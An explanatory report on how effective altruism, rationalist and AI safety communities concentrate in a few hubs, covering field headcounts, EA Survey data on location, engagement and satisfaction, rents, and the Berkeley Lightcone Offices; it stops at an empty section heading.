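# Effective altruism and AI safety communities in a few cities: how geographic concentration affects their members

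## The two communities and how their hubs formed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most, and then try to do it. Some give a tenth of their income to charities that prevent malaria, some campaign for farmed animals, and a growing number work on dangers that could end human civilisation, especially advanced artificial intelligence. Although anyone can take part from anywhere, many of the movement's organisations and most committed members are in four places: the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford and Washington. The AI safety field is concentrated in the same four places. It consists of the people and organisations working in research, policy and support roles to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Members use the word "hub" for a city or metropolitan area where many of these organisations and people are close enough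 to meet every week.

Someone in a hub may find colleagues, friends and housemates among the same few hundred people, while someone elsewhere may follow the same ideas online and see a local group once a month. Members have argued since about 2016 over whether people should move to a hub, according to *The SF Bay Area* (Ruby, 2020), a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Ruby quotes one writer who in 2018 called moving to the Bay Area one of the best things a person could do about existential risk (risk to humanity's survival). Another, in 2017, described enthusiastic people who leave for Berkeley, go quiet on social media, and six months later no longer seem like the people their friends knew.

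### Who belongs to what, and how many they are

A third group, the rationalist community, grew around LessWrong, a website where people discuss how to reason more accurately. The community is centred in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. Outsiders often take rationalists and EAs for one movement. Noahpinion's *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture* traces the rationalists to the Extropians, a group of 1990s futurists. It treats EA as a largely separate philosophical movement that shares some of the rationalists' social circles and joined the discussion of AI safety after the field's basic ideas were in place.

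The dates fit that account. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. EA got its name about a decade later. The institute first aimed to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans, but Yudkowsky came to fear the harm such a system might do, and the institute turned to preventing it.

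One person can belong to all three groups, or work in AI safety without belonging to the other two. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, spent his early adulthood among London's rationalists and briefly traded commodities before moving to Silicon Valley, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Funding also links the groups, since some funders of the nonprofits that spread Coxon's warning have ties to EA. The overlap varies by city. Berkeley's EAs mix with rationalists and work on AI far more than EAs in most places do, while San Francisco's include more people from other professions and causes.

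No one keeps a membership roll for EA or for the rationalists. The AI safety field is easier to count, because most of its workers have an employer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The same author had earlier estimated 400 for 2022, with 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work.

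That near-tripling probably overstates the growth. The author's fitted growth rate for non-technical staff is about 30% a year, which implies roughly 230 people in 2022, working back from 500. That is more than twice the earlier figure, so some of the rise seems to come from counting more organisations. The technical numbers are more consistent, since 600 people and 21% annual growth imply about 340 in 2022.

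Readers also disputed the analysis's headcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, said it had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 in the analysis, and pointed out that many academics do safety research without working for anything called a safety organisation. A reader at a Cambridge centre said the analysis had counted too many people there, because perhaps only a quarter of the 25 worked on the relevant questions.

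Counts depend most on the definition of safety staff inside the AI companies. The analysis counts 85 technical safety staff across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched online profiles for Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* and found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people who had taken part in schemes that pay outsiders to find software flaws. The three larger companies still said the figure was too low, but declined to give their own.

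MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, paid for a fuller count in spring 2026. The contractor who did the work described the difficulties in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) and left the totals to a later MATS report. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so a simple sum would have counted him four times. Another organisation trains young researchers in many subjects and spends perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI.

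The true number may be well above 1,100, but even at two or three times that, the field worldwide would be smaller than the staff of a large hospital. In any one city, it is small enough for people to know one another by name or reputation.

### From Oxford and New York to the Bay

EA began among philosophers in Oxford. Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can there in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd then founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The university already housed the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had started in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term survival. The institute closed in 2024.

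The Bay Area's first organisations mostly came from elsewhere. MIRI moved there in February 2005 for better contact with donors and the chance to find staff and collaborators, according to the notice that Ruby quotes. GiveWell, a charity evaluator from New York, came for similar reasons. GiveWell (2013) announced that it had completed its move to San Francisco by February of that year, with five full-time employees and one part-time, and that it shared an office with Good Ventures, a new foundation. Good Ventures had given $2 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2012. Before the move, GiveWell wrote that the two organisations worked so closely that they often felt like "a single team with a single agenda". GiveWell also hoped to reach more major donors in San Francisco than it could in New York, though its staff treated this as a hypothesis to investigate.

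That small shared office mattered because GiveWell Labs, the joint effort to look for causes beyond GiveWell's usual charities, grew into Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, so organisations that wanted a grant and people who wanted to understand the funder's priorities had a reason to be nearby.

80,000 Hours decided in 2016 to move to the Bay Area, had visas for its whole team by April 2017, and was back in the UK in 2019. By then AI companies had also begun to attract people to the region. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic there in 2021. Google, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley had long made the region a centre of AI research, so it might have become the main AI safety hub even if MIRI had never moved. By October 2026 the hub had become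 very compact. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the organiser of a picnic about AI risk chose a park by the water because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI.

London's hub grew around DeepMind, which was founded there in 2010 and later bought by Google, and more recently around the British government's AI Security Institute. Washington's hub formed around the federal government, because people who want to influence American policy need to be near the officials and legislators who make it. Some of the jobs also require citizenship or a security clearance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, opened in 2019, and advocacy groups followed. Although the field is small, people in one hub can know little about the work done in another. The contractor who did the count for MATS had never heard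 of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the larger advocacy groups, before finding that it had 34 employees.

Beijing is a useful comparison because it has much of what a hub needs. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes meeting plenty of talented people there who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but had no one to pay them. Such work can be a well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington or London, but in China it is "more of a hobby". ChinaTalk attributes this more to a lack of money than to ideology, though the two are hard to separate because Chinese law places charities under Communist Party leadership, which limits the independent organisations a rich donor could fund.

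### Why people go where others have gone

Economists call the gain from being near many others doing related work an agglomeration benefit. A violinist who loses a job in a city with six orchestras can audition for another without moving. In AI safety, people who live near others in the field have employers within a train ride, meet collaborators at dinner, and hear news in conversation months before anyone writes it down.

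A focal point, or Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling, is the option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station and cannot phone may both head for the big clock. Each goes there because they expect the other to think of it, even if another spot would be more comfortable to wait in.

Together the two can keep a community in a city that few of its members would have chosen. Suppose each of 500 people values a city at one point for every ten members who live there, plus whatever the city offers by itself. All 500 live in city A, which offers nothing else, so each gets 50 points. City B has no members, but its cheap housing and good weather are worth 10 points. If everyone moved to B, each would get 60. But the first person to move would drop from 50 points to about 10. The cities become equally good only when 200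 people have moved, at 30 points each. After that, the rest do better by moving too. Real people differ in how much they care about company, weather and rent, so no actual threshold is this neat. But the example shows how a better city can remain without members even when each person chooses sensibly.

Crowding can reduce the gain from agglomeration. Ruby quotes an account of a Berkeley winter gathering in which newcomers kept arriving for a community and found "a tiny number of well-connected people" whose time everyone wanted. Ruby chose the passage to illustrate a worry, so it doesn't show how common the experience was. It does suggest a limit to the gain, because new arrivals add possible friends but don't give the people everyone hopes to meet any more time.

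### Four explanations for a difference between places

If people in Berkeley are lonelier, better employed, or slower to voice disagreement than people with the same interests in Seattle, the difference could come from the place itself, selection effects, the nature of the work, or money and the power to hire or fund. These causes often act together. For example, a funder opens an office, the jobs attract people who will accept long hours, and the dinners those people hold make long hours seem normal. But the causes call for different remedies, and there are ways to tell them apart.

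If the place is responsible, the same person should change after moving there, and perhaps change back after leaving. The best evidence would come from asking people the same questions before and after a move, and also asking others who wanted to go but could not get a visa. The friend who saw people go quiet in Berkeley made a rough before-and-after comparison, but from a distance, and people may also stop posting online because they have a demanding job and live with new friends. The comparison is cleaner when a whole organisation relocates, as 80,000 Hours did twice, because the employer, the colleagues and most of the work stay the same.

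A selection effect is a difference between places that arises because different kinds of people move to them or stay in them. Matthew Khoriaty, one of the picnickers Marketplace interviewed, had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for an AI safety fellowship that paid a third as much. Someone who makes that choice would probably work hard and worry about AI in any city. Departures can also create a selection effect. If unhappy people leave, those who remain will look content even if the place is hard to live in.

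The Center for Applied Rationality is a Berkeley organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Ruby reports that in 2017 it found that having moved to the Bay Area because of the workshops was one of the strongest predictors of an increase in the good participants could expect to do. The move may have given them new opportunities. Or the workshops may have most affected the people who then moved, and they would have done more good wherever they lived. Records of what movers and stayers were doing before anyone moved would help to separate these explanations.

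Dependence on funders can produce effects that look like effects of location. A few dozen people worldwide decide on most AI safety grants. An applicant who has dinner with one of them may hesitate to criticise the funder's favourite project, but an applicant writing to the same person from Melbourne may be just as careful. Two comparisons can help separate the effects of money and place. One is between people in the same city who depend on the community for their salary and people who earn their living outside it. The other is between the same city before and after a large donor arrives or collapses, since the place and most of the people stay the same.

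That leaves the work itself. Many people in AI safety spend their days thinking about ways that humanity might die, and feel that little time remains. Everyone Marketplace's reporter spoke to at the picnic felt this urgency, including a researcher who was questioning her plans for a PhD, but people who spend a Sunday discussing how to slow AI down are not a random sample. Comparing AI safety researchers who live far from any hub with hub residents who work on something else, such as global health, would help separate the effects of the work from those of the place. Timing helps too. If researchers in Sydney slept as badly as those in San Francisco in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, the news was a more likely cause than where they lived.

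## Where members live and how satisfied they are: the EA Survey

EA has no membership list, but the EA Survey has run since 2014. The research organisation Rethink Priorities now conducts it every two years, and a few thousand people respond. Members in Berkeley answer the same questions as members who live far from any other EA, so the survey is useful for looking for effects of living in a hub.

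### Who answers

The notice for the latest round, *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), invited anyone who identified with EA or was engaged with the community "however loosely". It appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, with a link to share. The main part of the survey took about ten minutes. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences, offered one randomly chosen respondent $1,000 to give away. In a comment under the notice, a group organiser asked when the survey would close, to plan how to get members to fill it in.

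Figures for single cities are noisy, partly because turnout depends on local organisers. A group of fifteen people with a keen organiser may send in fifteen replies one year and four the next, after the organiser moves away. Total turnout also varies. *EA Survey 2022* had 3,567 respondents and its successor had 2,078, about 42% fewer, and no one knows whether the drop was spread evenly across cities.

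No one can check how well the sample represents the community. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* explains that many people don't respond, response rates probably differ between groups, the population is hidden and keeps changing, and there is no complete list of members to compare the sample with. The best estimate of coverage dates from 2019, when 2,513 people gave valid responses. Rethink Priorities' *Publications* reports that the organisation compared the survey with other data and estimated that it had reached about 40% of highly engaged members and a smaller share of everyone else. That implied about 2,315 highly engaged members and 6,500 active ones, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000 for active members.

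Committed members are more likely to answer the survey and, as the engagement figures below show, more likely to live in hubs, so the survey probably overstates the share of the movement that lives in hubs.

### Four cities and a long tail

In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, London had the most respondents, with 6.7% of the total. The Bay Area had 5.7%, Washington 3.8% and New York 3.3%. Together these four places account for less than a fifth of respondents, and a majority live outside the major hubs.

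| Survey | Bay Area | London | New York | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9% | 7% | 4% | – |
| 2019 | 6.5–8.8% | 5.3–7.3% | 3.8–5.1% | 1.7–2.3% |
| 2020 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 4.9% | – |
| 2022 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 5.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 3.8% |

London's lead over the Bay Area is too small to mean much. If the percentages are shares of all respondents, they correspond to about 139 people in London and 118 in the Bay Area, a difference of about 20. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the one-point gap would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

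The Bay Area's decline since 2018 looks more solid, but its size depends partly on whether the percentages include respondents who didn't name a city. About a quarter didn't in 2019. Including them in the total gives the lower figure in each 2019 range, and excluding them gives the higher one. For the Bay Area, the two figures differ by more than two percentage points, and the whole fall from 2018 to 2024 is just over three. If the 2018 percentage excluded people who skipped the question and later ones included them, counting them the same way every year would remove much of the drop.

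Even if the Bay Area's share really fell, people may not have left. The movement may have grown faster elsewhere, or Bay Area members may have stopped answering surveys or stopped calling themselves EAs. Elsey and Moss warn against inferring growth or decline from these figures, because local leaders' efforts to get people to respond can exaggerate or hide a change. They suggest, however, that Washington's rise may reflect a turn towards policy work.

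In the 2019 EA Survey, the Bay Area and London had far more EAs than their share of the population would predict. The Bay Area had about 2% of the US population but 21.5% of the American EAs in the survey, roughly eleven times its share. London had about 9% of the British population but 43% of the British EAs, nearly five times its share.

London's ratio is lower partly because of the city's size. Even if every British EA lived there, the ratio could only reach eleven. A fairer comparison is between residents of each city and people elsewhere in the same country. On the 2019 figures, a Bay Area resident was about 13 times as likely to be an EA who answered the survey as an American living elsewhere. A Londoner was nearly 8 times as likely as a Briton living elsewhere.

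These ratios would be smaller with a better comparison group, because EA draws heavily on graduates and people in technology, who are common in both cities. But it isn't clear which population to compare with. The ratios have also changed. The 2024 percentages imply that the Bay Area had about 17% of American respondents, down from 21.5%, while London had about half of British respondents.

Outside the big cities, members are thinly spread. Half of the respondents who named a city in 2019 lived in 22 cities, and 80% lived in 100. The survey found only one respondent in each of 192 cities. Rethink Priorities reports that 40% of EAs lived in cities where the survey found fewer than ten others.

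### Newcomers and movers

People who joined EA in its first years are much more likely to live in a hub than recent recruits. In the 2019 data, up to half of the earliest joiners lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge, compared with about 10% of the newest. The pattern is similar for countries. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 85 to 91% of the earliest joiners lived in the United States or Britain, while at least half of those who had joined since 2017 lived elsewhere.

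Respondents report where they live now, which may not be where they joined, so the results don't necessarily show that EA started in a few places and then spread. If people tend to find EA in places like Warsaw or Ohio and move to a hub five years later, recent joiners will always look more scattered than earlier ones, even if recruitment hasn't changed. Hub residents may also stay in EA longer because their jobs and friends are there.

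Rethink Priorities partly tested this by following each year's joiners through successive surveys. If many of them had moved to the United States or Britain, or if people elsewhere had dropped out faster, the two countries' share of each year's joiners should have risen over time, but it stayed about the same. So the spread across countries seems mostly real. The check can't detect moves within a country, such as from Ohio to Berkeley or from Leeds to London.

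Recent surveys also cover respondents' country of origin. Elsey and Moss found that 34.1% of respondents in Britain came from another country, compared with 12.4% in the United States. Switzerland had the highest proportion, at 62%, mostly from Germany. In the 2022 data, 1.8% of respondents were originally from India, but fewer than half as many lived there. Those who had left most often lived in the United States.

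Some of this movement has little to do with EA. A German who went to Zurich for a degree and found EA there counts the same as one who moved for a job at an EA charity. But members in the places people leave do notice EA drawing people away. In a comment on Dullaghan's *EA Survey 2018 Series*, an Australian described the country's loss of EAs to America and Britain as a running joke. The commenter wanted future surveys to ask which city people lived in when they first got involved. The answers would distinguish people who moved before finding EA from those who moved afterwards, and would also show moves within a country.

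### Committed members are more concentrated

The survey asks people to rate their engagement in EA on a five-point scale. Elsey and Moss found that 72% of respondents in Oxford chose the top level in 2024, compared with 51% in Washington and 49% in London. The share was 41% in Britain as a whole, 28% in other European countries and 24% in the United States. The most common answer in Toronto and Seattle was moderate engagement.

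Oxford's lead is large enough to be meaningful despite its small sample. Oxford had 44 respondents in 2019, and a similar number in 2024 would give a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The two-point gap between Washington and London is too small to indicate a real difference.

In the 2019 EA Survey, the Bay Area, London, Oxford and Cambridge had 19.5% of all respondents who named a city, but 32% of those who chose the top engagement level (132 of 414). The Bay Area had 62 of these highly engaged respondents and London had 38. Oxford had 25, more than New York, although New York had about twice as many EAs overall.

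Some of that gap comes from the wording of the scale, which gave leading an EA group or working at an EA organisation as examples of the highest level of engagement. People who live near those jobs are more likely to fit that description than people elsewhere who care as much and give the same share of their income. Membership of the EA Forum is a useful check because anyone can join online. About 27% of Forum members in the 2019 survey lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge. The figure was 19.5% for all respondents and 32% for the most engaged, so committed people are more concentrated in these places, though probably less than the engagement scale suggests.

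In a model of the 2020 data that adjusted for age, years in EA, student status and other traits, people in the 22 large cities that the survey listed by name still reported more engagement than people elsewhere. The difference also held among people who had joined EA between 2017 and 2019. But many of the 22 cities are not hubs, and the model doesn't show whether a city makes its residents more committed or attracts people who already are.

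Members' jobs may help explain why engagement differs between cities. Rethink Priorities found that in 2020 Oxford had the highest shares of respondents working in academia and at EA nonprofits, and that London, the Bay Area and Washington also had relatively high shares at EA nonprofits. Seattle had the highest share working in for-profit companies, and it was the only large EA city where engagement was clearly lower than in the smaller places. This pattern is consistent with organisations settling in a few cities and people committed enough to work for them following. If so, much of the difference in engagement between cities is a selection effect, though working at an EA charity surely deepens some people's involvement too.

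### Fewer members of local groups

Some of the cities with the most EAs have low membership in local groups, the city and university groups that hold meetings for people interested in EA. In 2024, only 21.9% of American respondents and 25.8% of British ones belonged to a local group, compared with between 40 and 80% in many other countries. Elsey and Moss identified London and especially the Bay Area as large hubs with low membership. Dullaghan found a similar pattern in 2018, when 25.6% of San Francisco respondents belonged to a group, compared with a majority in Boston, Vancouver and Oxford.

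How the survey recruits respondents exaggerates the contrast. In a small city, the people who hear about the survey are often those on the group organiser's mailing list, whereas Bay Area members have many other ways to hear about it. In some places, the group's members may also be nearly the only EAs.

But part of the difference may be real. Someone whose colleagues and housemates are EAs doesn't need a monthly meeting to meet others, and Elsey and Moss suggest that long-established communities contain more older members who stay involved without going to groups. So low group membership in the Bay Area is poor evidence that people there are isolated. Low membership would matter more to a newcomer without a job in the community, since a group is one of the few ways to join the community without an introduction.

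### Are people in hubs less satisfied?

Respondents also rate their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10. In 2024 the average was 6.9 in the United States, 7.0 in Britain and 7.4 in the rest of Europe. The United States and Britain, which have the most famous hubs, had the lowest averages among the larger countries, as they did in 2022.

The half-point gap is modest, at a little under a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings (about 1.7 points). The country averages are also weak evidence about hubs, because most American EAs don't live in one.

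The Bay Area alone could explain little of the gap in satisfaction between American and continental European respondents. It has about a sixth of American respondents. If all the other Americans were as satisfied as continental Europeans, at 7.4, the Bay Area's average would have to be about 4.4 to bring the country down to 6.9. No hub in the survey has an average near that low. London could explain more of Britain's lower satisfaction, because about half of British respondents live there. If everyone else in the country rated the community at 7.4, an average of 6.6 in London would produce the British figure.

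Direct comparisons between cities give little support to either suspicion. Rethink Priorities found in 2020 that satisfaction varied little across the major hubs, except in Seattle, where respondents were less satisfied than those in Boston, Chicago, London and the many smaller places that the analysis grouped together. The Bay Area didn't stand out, but it had around 136 respondents, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

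Chicago had the highest average satisfaction of any hub in 2024, even though the United States had the lowest of any country. Chicago's first place may be due to chance, since it had fewer respondents than New York, which had about 70, and one of the fifteen cities had to rank first. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that having many EAs in one city makes them unhappy with the community.

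American and British members have also been in EA longer, and people who joined earlier tend to be less satisfied. In 2024, satisfaction averaged 6.25 among people who had joined before 2010 and 7.55 among those who had joined that year. Elsey and Moss think this probably explains part of the gap between countries.

Time in EA probably doesn't explain the whole satisfaction gap between Americans and continental Europeans. A difference of 1.3 points over about 15 years is a little under 0.1 points a year. At that rate, Americans would need to have been in EA about five years longer than continental Europeans to account for a gap of half a point. The average respondent had been involved for less than six years, judging by average ages now and at joining, so a five-year difference between regions would be surprisingly large.

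Regressions separate these influences better, because they estimate the effect of each one while holding the others fixed. The analysis of the 2022 survey adjusted for age, gender, race, student status, years in EA, engagement, views on causes, and whether respondents were from the United States, but not for whether they lived in a hub. In a similar regression on the 2024 data, Americans were less satisfied even after the adjustments. So something about EA in America, or about Americans, seems to lower the ratings a little, but we can't tell from the model whether the effect is stronger in Berkeley than in Texas.

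Other characteristics of hub residents should raise their ratings. In 2024 highly engaged respondents averaged 7.33, against 6.83 for the less engaged, and those who gave AI risk a high priority were also more satisfied. Britain has the most engaged respondents of any large country, and they rate AI risk relatively highly, yet their satisfaction is low. This makes the British result more puzzling, and it is perhaps the survey's best evidence that living in a hub has some drawback the averages don't show.

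Americans and Britons were already less satisfied in 2020, so the gap can't have begun with the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of EA's largest donors. Ratings fell after the collapse, to an average of 6.95 among people who answered the 2022 survey in the weeks that followed.

The survey also misses some of the people whose answers would matter most. Someone who moves to Berkeley, spends two miserable years there and then leaves EA will probably not fill in the next questionnaire. If they instead go home to Denver and stay in EA, their answers will lower Denver's average satisfaction rather than Berkeley's.

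Some respondents mentioned location when they explained their ratings in 2020, mostly to complain about distance. The community report of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* lists the most common reasons for low ratings as a lack of interest in the causes EA favours and a lack of diversity, which for some meant geographic diversity. Nearly 10% of those who explained their rating wanted the community to grow, gain influence, or do more in their area or field. A separate question asked what held back respondents' impact. Money came first, the lack of an EA or professional network second, and where they lived further down the list. In 2019, 28% of respondents had said that having no close friends in EA was a barrier to getting more involved. That problem is probably more common in the 192 cities with only one respondent than in London.

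The survey has one relevant question on health, and its published results aren't broken down by city. In 2024, 36.9% of respondents thought that EA had improved their mental health and 14.3% that it had harmed it. Highly engaged respondents were more likely than less engaged ones to report both harm (18.3% against 8.9%) and improvement (39.9% against 32.9%). Since highly engaged people cluster in hubs, hubs probably have a higher share of people who report each effect, even if living in a hub doesn't itself affect mental health.

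### The price of living near other members

Most of the cities where EAs gather are expensive. In 2019 Rethink Priorities looked up city-centre rents for one-bedroom flats in the 37 cities with at least ten respondents, using Numbeo, a website that collects prices from its users. Only five had rents below $1,000 a month: Berlin, Cologne, Prague, Christchurch in New Zealand, and Blackpool in the north of England, which was by far the cheapest.

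Across all 37 cities, the number of EAs and the rent had a correlation of 0.73, where 0 would be no straight-line relationship and 1 would be a perfect one. Most of that came from the few cities with the most EAs. Without the top three, the correlation fell to 0.49, and without the top four, it was 0.34. Rents and EA numbers rise together because large, rich cities have high rents and also have the universities and employers that attract EAs, not because EAs push up the rent in places like San Francisco.

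Rethink Priorities suggests that rents may be a barrier for people who want to live and work near other EAs. Such a barrier also affects who ends up in a hub, because only people with savings, a high salary, a grant or a willingness to share a house can stay. Some of the differences between hub residents and everyone else may therefore reflect how much money people had before they moved. The rent figures are seven years old, so they are better for comparing cities than for planning a move.

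### AI safety workers in the survey

The EA Survey is a poor source on people who work on AI safety. An engineer on an AI company's safety team who has never been to an EA event probably never sees the survey link. In 2024 the survey had about 118 Bay Area respondents across all causes and jobs, while the AI safety field alone employs hundreds of people there.

In the 2020 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities found that Bay Area respondents rated AI risk higher as a cause than respondents in Chicago or the smaller places did. In 2018, 20.3% of American respondents and 14.0% of British ones chose AI as their top cause, but by 2024 the British gave it relatively more weight than the Americans did. These ratings don't show who works in AI safety, since people in other fields can consider AI risk the most important problem in the world, and staff at an AI safety institute may prefer to give to malaria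 charities.

The published results can't separate the effects of members' work from the effects of where they live, because Rethink Priorities has reported satisfaction by place and by views on causes, but not by both together. It offers custom analyses to organisers and other decision-makers, and has written separate reports for some cities and countries, so one of them may be able to get a combined breakdown just by asking.

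The data might also show whether people who moved to a hub between the 2022 and 2024 surveys became more or less satisfied than people who stayed where they were. More than 90% of respondents to those surveys logged in or gave an email address, which lets Rethink Priorities match one person's answers across years, as it has already done to study changes in members' political views. The sample would be small, because about three in four of the 2022 respondents could not be found in the 2024 data, and it would exclude people who quit EA between the surveys.

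## The Lightcone Offices in Berkeley, 2021 to 2023: access to an office as a mark of status

From August 2021 to March 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong, ran a free shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and on EA and rationalist projects. How community members in the Bay Area got to know one another, and whom they left out, depended partly on this office. Three small organisations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main office there. Independent researchers and participants in SERI MATS, the training programme now called MATS, also used it.

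In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who founded the office, and his colleague Ben Pace explained why they were closing it. The piece consists mostly of messages they had posted to the office's users. They estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the office, including guests and people who came only for parties. About 100 had more or less permanent access.

The offices cost $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 in food and drink, and $5,000 in contractors. With about $75,000 of staff time, that came to roughly $1.4 million a year, or $14,000 for each person with permanent access. The total was higher than these rates suggest because the team rented two floors for five or six months, and one member later put the full cost at nearly $3 million. Lightcone had started in ready-made offices rented from WeWork to find out whether people wanted an office at all. It then spent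 about a year deciding where to move, and paid about one and a half times the rent it needed to. Its money came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, in 2022, the charitable fund set up by FTX.

### How a free desk can create a hierarchy

When Lightcone closed the office, Pace offered to help users rent their rooms directly from WeWork, for $1,000 to $6,000 a month depending on the number of desks. So desks weren't scarce, but WeWork couldn't offer a free place among the other users, with lunch included. More people will want that than a team can take, so someone has to choose who gets in.

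According to Pace, Lightcone invited people whose work on existential risk it respected, and people and organisations in good standing in EA, such as those with widely read research or major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. It kept out people who it thought had broken important norms, for example by lying or committing sexual assault, and people it expected many others to find repellent or frightening. Over the last year, good standing in EA had mattered most in Pace's decisions.

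When an office admits people because of their standing, access can raise their standing further and make the decision to admit them look like good judgement. Suppose two researchers are equally able, but only one has a grant from a large funder and so gets a keycard. Over lunch, that researcher learns which questions the funders care about, finds a co-author, and gets comments on a draft from someone influential. A year later, that researcher has a better publication record than the other and a second grant, and much of the difference is due to the office.

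Access also serves as a recommendation. In 2022 a visitor who was encouraging others to spend a summer in Berkeley said that impressive people you meet in an office there give you some trust immediately, because they assume you have already passed several filters. One reader replied that parts of the advice could pass for a general guide to social climbing if the community's name were changed. A year later the visitor added that much of the benefit had depended on which spaces they could use, and that many people got substantially less out of Berkeley.

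Newcomers to Berkeley who lacked access to the offices knew where the useful lunches were and which of their friends could walk in. In a city without such an office, they might never hear about a lunch they had missed. Lightcone let members bring guests, which they did often, so access wasn't strictly limited to members. But guests depended on a member's goodwill, so an invitation became another favour that members could grant.

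The people who control admission also come under pressure, because applicants have a reason to please them and members have opinions about who else should be admitted. A researcher who had worked in the office since soon after it opened thought that offering free space had forced Lightcone to turn many people down, and that the resulting status conflicts had burned out the team. The researcher advised anyone planning a similar office to charge for space, even if grants covered most of the price, and to select for something other than general competence or prestige, such as curiosity about how agents work. The researcher thought a good criterion would exclude some high-status people. Another user strongly disagreed with the suggested criterion, arguing that an office full of people who shared one approach could lock the field into it.

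### The founder's account

Habryka complained about the hierarchy in October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed, so he wasn't reacting to the scandal. He wrote that the Bay Area's inner-circle dynamics had become much worse since Lightcone and Constellation, another Berkeley office, had opened and more money and status had arrived. Although he considered himself well informed, he had felt worried and stressed about being excluded from some important event or circle. If the founder of one of the offices felt that way, having a keycard can't have been enough to make people feel secure.

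He also reported strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward. He gave in, which he thought was probably "a terrible mistake". Pace's admission rules covered some of the same people, since he gave a lack of basic social skills as one reason others might find someone repellent. Pace regretted the rule but presented it as a normal part of running an office. Both men made these decisions, so their accounts are good evidence of how Lightcone chose people but weaker evidence of the effects on those it refused, and neither gives a number.

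Habryka partly distrusted his own account. He suspected he felt alienated because his social world was becoming more professional, and noted that people in that position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways. He also felt that EA's aggressive recruitment had displaced many rationalists in the Bay Area, and that he and people he respected were losing status as the field came to expect advanced knowledge of machine learning. A founder whose group is losing status may notice hierarchy more than a newcomer who benefits from it.

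Berkeley seems to have had problems with status before the office opened. In *Something about Status Ladders in Berkeley*, a LessWrong discussion that apparently predates the office, one commenter apologised to someone who had described bad experiences and offered a confidential contact for reporting them. So Lightcone probably didn't create the hierarchy, but it did add a locked office and a small team that had to decide who could enter.

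### Do people think better away from Berkeley?

Many people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had told Habryka that their social environment made it hard to think clearly. Many of them said that leaving Berkeley, or keeping some distance from the core of the community, had improved their thinking. Several people he had considered promising a few years earlier now wanted to stay away. Habryka said he didn't know whether the evidence supported their reports of being more productive.

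A reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked what the mechanism might be. A commenter who appears to be Habryka blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules, where people feel they must adopt certain views and display "good judgement" to operate. The commenter added that the pressure had become harsher after FTX fell, because grants were scarcer and a reputation for being reasonable mattered more.

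That is plausible, but other explanations would also fit the reports. Someone who leaves Berkeley also leaves its parties, visitors and gossip, and may think better because they have whole afternoons free. People who have moved away have a reason to believe the move was wise, and those who still think well in Berkeley have no improvement to report. The accounts from Habryka's contacts are enough to take the idea seriously, but testing it would require comparing people's work before and after they left.

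The effect of money is also hard to isolate. In October 2022 Habryka thought that a surge of money had made the inner circles worse, and after the collapse the shortage of money seemed to make conformity worse. Both could be true, since plentiful grants attract people who want them and scarce grants make each funding decision matter more. But if hierarchy gets worse both when funding rises and when it falls, the level of funding alone can't explain it. In both periods, people's careers depended on the opinions of a small group, many of whom they met in person.

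A participant in SERI MATS had the opposite experience. They estimated that being able to talk to many researchers at the office over the summer had more than tripled their rate of learning, compared with a previous environment where nobody else worked on alignment. This is also a self-report, and part of the gain may have come from the programme's mentors. The estimate needn't conflict with the reports Habryka heard. A crowded office helps beginners find out what others already know, but an experienced researcher developing an unpopular idea may need fewer people around who will judge it early.

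### Pace's reasons and the users' side

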